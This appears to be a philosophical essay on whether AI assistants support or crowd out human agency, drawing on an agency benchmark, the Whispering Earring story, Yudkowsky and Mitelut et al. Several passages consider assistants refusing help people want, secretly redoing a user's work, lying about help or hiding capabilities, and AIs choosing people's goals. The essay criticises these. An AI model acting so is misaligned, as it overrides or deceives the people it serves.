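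The study tested 25 models. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25% compared with 56% for Meta's. Anthropic's also did best at leaving important decisions to the user (60%), while xAI's did worst (18%). Several recent models scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, while twelve older ones scored below 10%. But newer models were not always better. Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from about 90% to between 12% and 24% within one generation. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so the scores do not describe today's assistants.

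The learning tests come closest to self-performance goals. In one, a statistics student asks the assistant to help her work out why a number keeps falling as she adds variables to her analysis, "without directly explaining it". Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway and scored zero, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment with random variables and scored ten. The average of 34% means that these assistants often gave away the answer after being asked not to. The users had already said what kind of help they wanted, so this failure had little to do with the difficulty of inferring people's wishes.

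The benchmark is less informative about people who want something done for them. In its tests on important decisions, a stressed user asks the assistant to choose and says she will act on its answer. The assistant scores well if it declines. Sturgeon and colleagues reason, sensibly, that nobody should decide whether to quit a job in a single exchange with a chatbot. But in the lottery experiment described earlier, about a quarter of people would pay to have someone else choose, and for smaller decisions it would be odd to say that refusing them supports their agency.

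Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users will prefer assistants with lower scores. An experienced user, for instance, may know that her request is vague and want a quick attempt instead of a question. They also warn developers not to use the scores as training targets. The learning tests show why. Every user in them wants guidance, so a model that gave hints to everybody would score as well as one that gave them only to people who asked. To distinguish the two models, the tests would need to include the same questions from someone like Ann and deduct points if the assistant made her work out the answer.

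## Whether maximising a person's welfare crowds out agency worth having

Instead of measuring what a person is able to do, a designer could train an assistant simply to make her life go as well as possible. This seems to leave nothing out, since anything that is good for her is part of her welfare. But one argument concludes that the better such an assistant became, the less of her life she would live herself:

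1. In many of her choices, some option would be better for her than the one she would pick.
2. The better the helper, the more of these options it finds.
3. A helper that maximises her welfare acts on every improvement it finds, or recommends it.
4. Each improvement she accepts replaces a choice or a piece of work that would have been hers.
5. A perfect helper therefore leaves her very little to decide or do.
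6. Deciding and doing things has value for her beyond the results.
7. So perfect help takes something valuable from her.

The first five steps are a prediction, and they could all be true without anybody losing anything. A person who wanted only the results would welcome the fifth. The sixth step turns the prediction into an objection. It requires only that enough of the choices a perfect helper takes over have value of their own, as those in Ben's woodwork do. Other choices may have no such value, and Ann can happily hand over her cupboard.

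The second step may also reinforce itself. Good advice gives a person a reason to ask again, and the more she asks, the less she practises. Her own choices then get worse, so the helper can improve on more of them. Something like this happened in the experiments on persistence, which tested fractions and reading, but only over a quarter of an hour, so the effect may not hold over a lifetime.

The third and sixth steps are in tension. If choosing for herself is good for her, taking a choice away deprives her of something good, so an option that is slightly better in other respects may not be better overall. The argument therefore applies only to a helper that overlooks or misjudges this loss.

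### The earring that is always right

The argument's best-known illustration is a short story in Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), usually called *The Whispering Earring*. A topaz earring whispers advice that is always better than anything its wearer would have thought of. It aims only at her happiness, even if that means doing a mediocre job at work and going home to bed. At first it advises her only on major decisions, then on when to sleep and what to eat for breakfast, and finally, in a language of hisses and clicks, on which muscle to contract and how far. She comes to obey by reflex, and usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. Priests preparing the wearers' bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away, while the parts that handle reflexes have swollen.

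One of Scott Alexander's first readers complained that the wasted brains made the earring too easy to refuse, and suggested a subtler device, a pair of glasses with a dial. The glasses would make a dishonest trader look dishonest and salad taste wonderful. The wearer would still make every decision herself, and she would make it better. At a low setting, the glasses would protect her only from the tricks that work best on her. They are a difficulty for the fourth step of the argument because they replace some of the judgement that used to go into a choice, but never the choice itself. Whether that is a loss depends on the kind of judgement, since few people would miss having to work out who is trying to cheat them.

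The earring first tells every new wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this, it never repeats it, and everything it says afterwards is the best advice for someone who has decided to keep it on. Since the earring is always right, its first suggestion must already account for whatever she stands to lose, including her agency. In the story, no wearer on record regretted following the earring's advice, and all who disobeyed it were sorry. Taken literally, this means that every long-term wearer regretted keeping it on, because each of them had disobeyed its first suggestion.

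### Whether the wearer is still living her life

Another early reader saw no problem, because a good life is being lived and there is no reason to care who is living it. Scott Alexander asked in reply whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that eats a person's brain, takes over her goals and goes on to live much the same life, only better.

Defenders of the earring can say that the worm is an unfair comparison. After most of the wearer's brain has gone, she still behaves like someone with a past, a family and tastes of her own. The information behind that behaviour must be stored somewhere, and the earring is the only place left. Greg Egan wrote stories about a jewel that sits in a person's head and learns to predict the brain's responses, until surgeons can remove the brain and let the jewel control the body. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is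 the continuity of a person's memories, character and intentions. On a view like his, the wearer may have moved into the earring rather than been replaced by it.

Egan's jewel makes the decisions its owner would have made, including the mistakes, whereas the earring makes better ones. The earring has to predict Edith's choices to improve on them, but that doesn't make it Edith, just as a wife who can predict what her husband will order has not become her husband. Even if Edith had somehow moved into the earring, she would have proved her conjecture only if her own way of thinking had produced the proof, and the earring is attractive because it doesn't have to rely on her way of thinking.

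A second defence is that the story makes struggle seem valuable when it isn't. On this view, people put up with effort and uncertainty because they had no perfect adviser, and later persuaded themselves that the struggle was good for them. Medication can make it easier for someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to start her work, and hardly anybody accuses her of giving up her agency by taking it. A person who uses a wheelchair may lose strength in his legs, but he can get to many more places. People with depression want to be happier, and few of them value the struggle.

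This is right about much of life, but in these cases the help enables a person to do what she wants. The woman who takes medication then writes the report herself, whereas the earring would move her fingers for her.

The defence fails when a person takes up an activity for its difficulty. A chess champion who copies an engine's moves wins more games but plays less chess. One of the story's first readers similarly said that working things out in a video game is more fun than following a guide. A person might be tempted to wear the earring to a job interview but have no wish to wear it while playing her favourite game, which would be strange if effort were only ever a burden. A whole life isn't necessarily like a game of chess, but most lives contain both job interviews and games, and an earring that never stops whispering gives advice during both.

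### Advice for someone who wants to solve a Sudoku

One reader asked Scott Alexander what the earring could tell a person whose goal is defined in terms of her own thinking, such as someone who counts a Sudoku as solved only if she does the reasoning.

An AI helping someone who wants to solve a number puzzle herself can't tell her which digit goes in the corner. It also can't guide her pencil with clicks, because then she would be filling in the grid by reflex. It can tell her to choose the medium puzzle, sit by the window, and tear out the solutions page before she starts. When she is stuck, it can suggest a walk. Otherwise, the best it can do is keep quiet until she has finished.

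The reader was not sure that an earring that did this would be a problem, since the person would get the mental exercise she wanted. That seems right, but it makes the story harder to interpret. A wearer with many such goals would spend much of her day thinking, on the earring's advice, and her neocortex would not waste away. So either the wearers had hardly any such goals, or the earring did not serve those goals. The story supports the second explanation, because the earring tells people what will make them happiest, and a person can want to solve a puzzle herself even when something else would make her happier.

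### How much of the money is hers

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, imagines a powerful AI whose goal is for a certain person to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives her $250. By one count, 99.975% of the result is her own doing, but by another none of it is, because if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million.

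Now suppose the AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, and she ends up with $1,999,750. It has given her 4,000 times as much as under the first policy. Yet one of the two positions in Yudkowsky's imagined debate holds that it has interfered with her life less, because every dollar she earned made her a dollar richer. If *e* is what she earns, the first policy leaves her with the larger of *e* and $1,000,000, so earnings below a million make no difference to what she ends up with. The second leaves her with *e* + $1,000,000.

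Topping her up to a million gives her a financial backstop. Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways such help can do harm. It can cut the link between a person's choices and what happens to her, or she can come to rely on it and stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. An AI might prevent the second harm by lying about how much it would help. But people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do, for much the same reason that they refuse the experience machine.

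The essay also contains a serious objection to this preference. An AI that had only $250 to give would do the same thing as the first AI, yet the person would mind only one of them. It seems unfair to ask an AI to serve someone whose utility depends on how the AI reached its decision. Yudkowsky replies that people sometimes do care how an outcome comes about, though not when they are trying to cure cancer, and that a good AI should respect this even if it is inconvenient.

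One reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested, more simply, that what matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked less hard. This makes the preference much less mysterious, because the AI can promise in advance to give $250 and no more. But a utility function that scores only what happens can't capture the preference, because a complete record of who did what would show the same $250 payment in both cases. The function must also take account of the AI's policy.

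Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could avoid the problem by giving people a world with better rules, which stay the same and are simple enough to understand, and otherwise leaving them alone. He argues that people would pray to anything that resembled a god, but they respond to gravity by learning how it works and building aeroplanes. The proposal came from courts following precedent, which makes the law predictable enough for people to plan around. He offers it as a minimum standard for any alternative.

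Rules that good may not stay simple. One reader objected that the improvements people want in life are complex by the standards of physics, so rules that delivered them might amount to an intelligence making judgements. A world without meddling also offers little to people who want someone to intervene. Ann could rely on oak and hinges to behave predictably but would still have nowhere to put her plates, and stable rules would not console a mother whose child has a rare disease.

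### When the options themselves disappear

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can take agency from people while doing exactly what they intend. They define agency as the future availability of worthwhile goals that a person could reach, so their main fear is that lives will become narrower, not that machines will do all the work. An AI that aims for people's approval can earn it by solving their problems or by making their wants easier to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues expect a capable AI to drift towards the second because it is less work, and they doubt that people would notice, since a person can feel in control without being in control.

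Simulations illustrate this with a person who repeatedly chooses among four options. One pays 1 every time, another pays 100 one time in a hundred, and the other two fall in between, so that all four average 1. In the first simulation, an AI only watches and estimates what each option is worth. In 31% of cases it ranked the option that pays 10 one time in ten highest, and in only 18% the one that pays 100, although the two were worth the same. In the second simulation, random events push the value of each option up or down. Over 10,000 choices, the person kept choosing all four about equally often.

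In the third simulation, the AI also recommends the option it thinks she values most, and its influence makes her value that option more, by 1/200 of the size of the random pushes. She ends up choosing only one option, because the random pushes partly cancel out, while each nudge from the AI makes another in the same direction more likely.

This result depends on the nudge, which Mitelut and colleagues built into the simulation. The rules make the AI's advice change the person's tastes whether or not that helps the AI, so it never learns that narrowing them is useful. The simulation therefore shows where such feedback would lead, but gives little reason to think that an AI aligned with people's intentions would create it. The person also collected more reward once she had settled on a single option.

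A more basic objection is that people generally intend to keep their options open, so an AI that took those options away would not be aligned with their intentions. Mitelut and colleagues foresee this, and would accept an AI aligned with people's intentions if its task were to preserve their long-term agency. The remaining disagreement is about method. They want agency to have its own term in the AI's objective, so that protecting it doesn't depend on the AI working out that people want it protected.

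Their term adds up the value of the goals still open to a person and discounts any goal that an action would make harder to reach. Suppose she has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 9 and lower the other to 3. A plain sum would rise from 10 to 12. If the damaged goal counts at only a fifth of its value, the sum falls to 9 + 0.6 = 9.6, so the AI doesn't act. This would protect the variety in a person's life. Like Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, it doesn't help Ben unless the goals specify who does the building.

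### Whether a true welfare maximiser would hold back

An obvious reply to the crowding-out argument is that a helper which crowds people out is bad at maximising welfare. If losing agency makes a person worse off, a true maximiser will count that loss and stop helping when it exceeds the gain. The earring in "The Whispering Earring" passes this test, because the first thing it whispers is that the wearer would be better off taking it off.

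The reply works if achievement and choice are part of welfare and the AI gives them the right weight. On Ben's numbers, coaching him with a backstop scores 8.04 and building the cupboard for him scores only 3, so an AI that measures his welfare this way leaves the woodwork to him. The reply does not work for a hedonist AI, which would choose to repair the cupboard's joints in secret. The AI would not be making a mistake by its own standard, so making it more capable would not help.

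An AI with the right theory can still measure badly, because results are easy to count but the value of doing something oneself has to be estimated from hints. Suppose the AI subtracts 2 points for the delay and effort of a winter in the garage. Coaching with a backstop is then worth 1 + 0.72*w*, where *w* is the weight Ben puts on building the cupboard himself, and the AI chooses it over building the cupboard at once only if it thinks *w* is above about 2.8. Ben's *w* is 7. But if the AI assumed that doing things himself mattered as much to Ben as to the average person in the lottery experiment, where it made up about 5% of the total, it would set *w* near 0.16 and build the cupboard. Subtracting the 2 points may also be a mistake, since Ben was looking forward to the winter in the garage.

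Small handovers are easier to get wrong than large ones. Suppose a person makes 1,000 choices a year, and each one she hands over gains her 0.4 points in better results. Losing a few choices hardly matters to her but losing most of them matters a lot, so suppose that handing over *k* choices subtracts *k*²/1,000 points. The first handover subtracts a thousandth of a point and the last subtracts about 2.

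| Choices handed over | Gain in results | Loss of agency | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.001 | +0.4 |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 400 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | −600 |

An assistant that counts the choices it has already taken over stops at 200. One that considers each choice separately, as if she still made the other 999 herself, calculates a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.001 every time. It therefore takes over all 1,000, even though the last 800 are not worth taking over.

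Keeping count is not difficult for a single assistant that remembers what it has done. It is much harder if one company's program plans her meals, another answers her letters and a third manages her money. Each could take very little from her, even if together they take a lot.

The reply shows that maximising welfare doesn't inevitably crowd out agency worth having. To know whether a particular assistant would avoid crowding it out, someone would have to check what that assistant counts as welfare and whether it keeps a running total of it.

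### Promoting a person's good and sharing her ends

A welfare maximiser treats people as a benefactor does, working out what would be good for them and bringing it about. In *Against Beneficence* (2008), the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan argued that this is the wrong way for adults to love each other. According to Tillman's *Love and Other Emotions Across Time* (2025), she proposed that lovers should instead share each other's ends, meaning their goals and projects. She was arguing against Harry Frankfurt, whose account of love she thought fitted a parent and child better than two adults.

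Her view consists of two norms. Under the norm of selection authority, a person's choice of a project gives her partner a reason to pursue it with her rather than spend the effort on something else worthwhile. Under the norm of judgment authority, the partner treats her choice as if it were evidence that the project is worth pursuing. Either norm can give way, for instance if the project is immoral.

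An assistant that followed these norms would treat both neighbours well. It would support Ben's woodwork because he had chosen it, without needing to calculate how much achievement a person needs. Ann never chose woodwork, so the assistant would not press it on her, as one guided by an objective list theory might.

If Ben wants to build the cupboard himself, an assistant that picks up a saw and joins in spoils the project it meant to share. Tillman mentions Melissa Fahmy's helpful distinction between sharing an end with someone and sharing in that person's end. Two people who paint a room together share an end with each other. A man who gets up at six to time his sister's training runs shares in her end. He may want her to finish the marathon as much as she does, but running it for her would not help her finish it. So someone can share in an end that only another person can fulfil, by wanting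 that person to do so themselves. The term "Ben builds it" in the assistant's reward function expresses such an end.

Some philosophers separate love from results. Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, list Ebels-Duggan and J. David Velleman among those who distinguish love from care. Velleman describes love as an attitude towards a person, not towards any result. An assistant can't have quite that attitude, because its designers have to give it something to aim at, but that aim can be something the person does.

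Ebels-Duggan thought that someone who could see no value in their partner's central project would end up humouring them. Her example is a professional birdwatcher whose partner tries to appreciate birds and fails, and so treats her somewhat like a child in a game. Tillman disagrees. He describes an atheist who thinks his devout Muslim partner is wrong to give so much of her time to the mosque, and argues that their love need not be any worse for it. He thinks lovers have to share the ends that sustain their relationship, such as loyalty, but not the ends each would have had without it.

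An assistant probably needs even less agreement than lovers do. It might think woodwork is a poor use of Ben's winter and still order the right hinges, as long as that opinion didn't affect its help. Feigned enthusiasm would be worse than none, since Ben would have reason to feel humoured if he found out.

The two models recommend different responses when a person chooses badly. If Ben planned to cross the Atlantic in a boat he had made from his spare oak, a benefactor would try to stop him, whereas someone who shared his ends would begin by presuming that he had chosen well. They should quickly drop that presumption here, as Ebels-Duggan allows. The benefactor's model is also needed for people who have no ends to share, such as someone so depressed that she wants nothing. In *Love First*, White (2025) treats caring about people's well-being and respecting their autonomy as rival ways to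 respond to their humanity, and proposes love for everyone as a better one. An assistant that serves adults with projects of their own can usually put their ends first and offer its opinions about their well-being only in emergencies.

### Withholding help from people who want it

Paternalism means overriding a person's wishes for her own good. Refusing to help can be just as paternalistic as giving unwanted help, which is the more familiar case. An assistant that gave the crowding-out argument too much weight might only encourage Ann and leave her to work with the planks alone, even if she wanted help.

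An assistant can harm people by refusing to do things for them. The children's author who couldn't draw had given up on her books until an AI made the pictures, and if it had insisted that she take drawing lessons, the books might never have existed. A man appealing against the loss of his disability benefit wants to pay his rent, and he could lose his home while learning to draft an appeal. Rich people have always paid secretaries and accountants to do what they didn't want to do themselves, and few philosophers have worried about rich people's agency. It would be odd to start worrying about agency when everybody else can afford the same service.

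Mitelut and colleagues come close to this danger. They argue that AI systems rather than people must increasingly judge which actions preserve agency, because the effects are too complicated for people to foresee. They also consider it quite feasible that AIs that select people's goals for them would be safer than AIs that pursue the goals people choose. An argument for protecting people's control over their lives has gone wrong if it leads to giving that control to a machine. The worry about foresight is reasonable, since hardly anyone could keep track of a thousand small handovers of control. But an assistant that keeps count can show the person the total and let her decide what to do about it.

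People can also set limits for themselves. One of Scott Alexander's readers would wear the earring for a day or two a week, and take it off for a month if it ever gave advice with no plausible reason behind it. The drawback of this rule is that a superior adviser's most valuable advice may be advice the wearer can't make sense of. Someone else might wear it until her debts were paid and then make her own decisions. An assistant that enforces such a limit is no more paternalistic than a friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes at the smoker's request.

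### Achievement when the AI could do it at once

Suppose the assistant gets all this right and leaves Ben to build his oak cupboard himself. He still knows that it could make a better one overnight. That knowledge alone might make his winter's work pointless.

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best reason to think that maximising a person's welfare need not crowd out agency worth having. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but the rules forbid her to walk over and drop it in, which would be more efficient. She accepts the rules because without them there would be no golf. Having an easier way available doesn't undermine the game, because playing it means choosing not to use that way.

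Suits went on to imagine a utopia where machines supply whatever people want. By this definition, a man there who builds a house by hand is playing a game, because he has turned down a more efficient way to get a house for the sake of building one. Ben is in almost the same position. Chess suggests that such activities can survive superior machines. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and phones can now beat grandmasters, but people still play chess and admire a grandmaster's win.

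But unlike chess, the search for a cure was never a game. If an AI already has the cure, finding it again will save nobody. Ben never thought the world needed his cupboards, so he loses little. Edith loses a good deal, because she wanted to be the one who settled her conjecture. Suits saw that people would be tempted to deny this. Near the end of his book, the people in utopia can't bear the thought that they are only playing. They convince themselves that hand-built houses are better than the machines' houses and that old scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines. The ban would protect their self-respect, but it would harm people who just needed a house.

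In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers how much purpose people could lose in a "solved world", where technology does everything better than they can. The problem goes deeper than the loss of paid work. Many leisure activities would lose their usual reasons too, since nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to shop if a program knew their taste better than they did. Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain, including pleasure, activities that people enjoy for their own sake, and purposes that they create by adopting self-performance goals, which require their own effort. Some purposes would not have to be invented. Honouring a dead parent, for example, may require the son or daughter to do it in person, much as the bedtime story requires the father.

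An obstacle is harder to live with when a person can remove it just by asking. If Dora gives up halfway up her mountain, she still has to climb down, but Ben can ask the assistant for a finished cupboard any evening a joint goes wrong, so he has to choose the woodwork again every day until spring. He could make this easier by telling the assistant in November to refuse all requests for a finished cupboard before March. That would be a rule in Suits's sense, because he would be accepting it for the sake of building the cupboard himself. If the assistant instead hid what it could do, so that he had to build the cupboard himself, he would face the same obstacle without having accepted any rule. When he found out, he could fairly complain that he had spent the winter on a challenge somebody else had set him.
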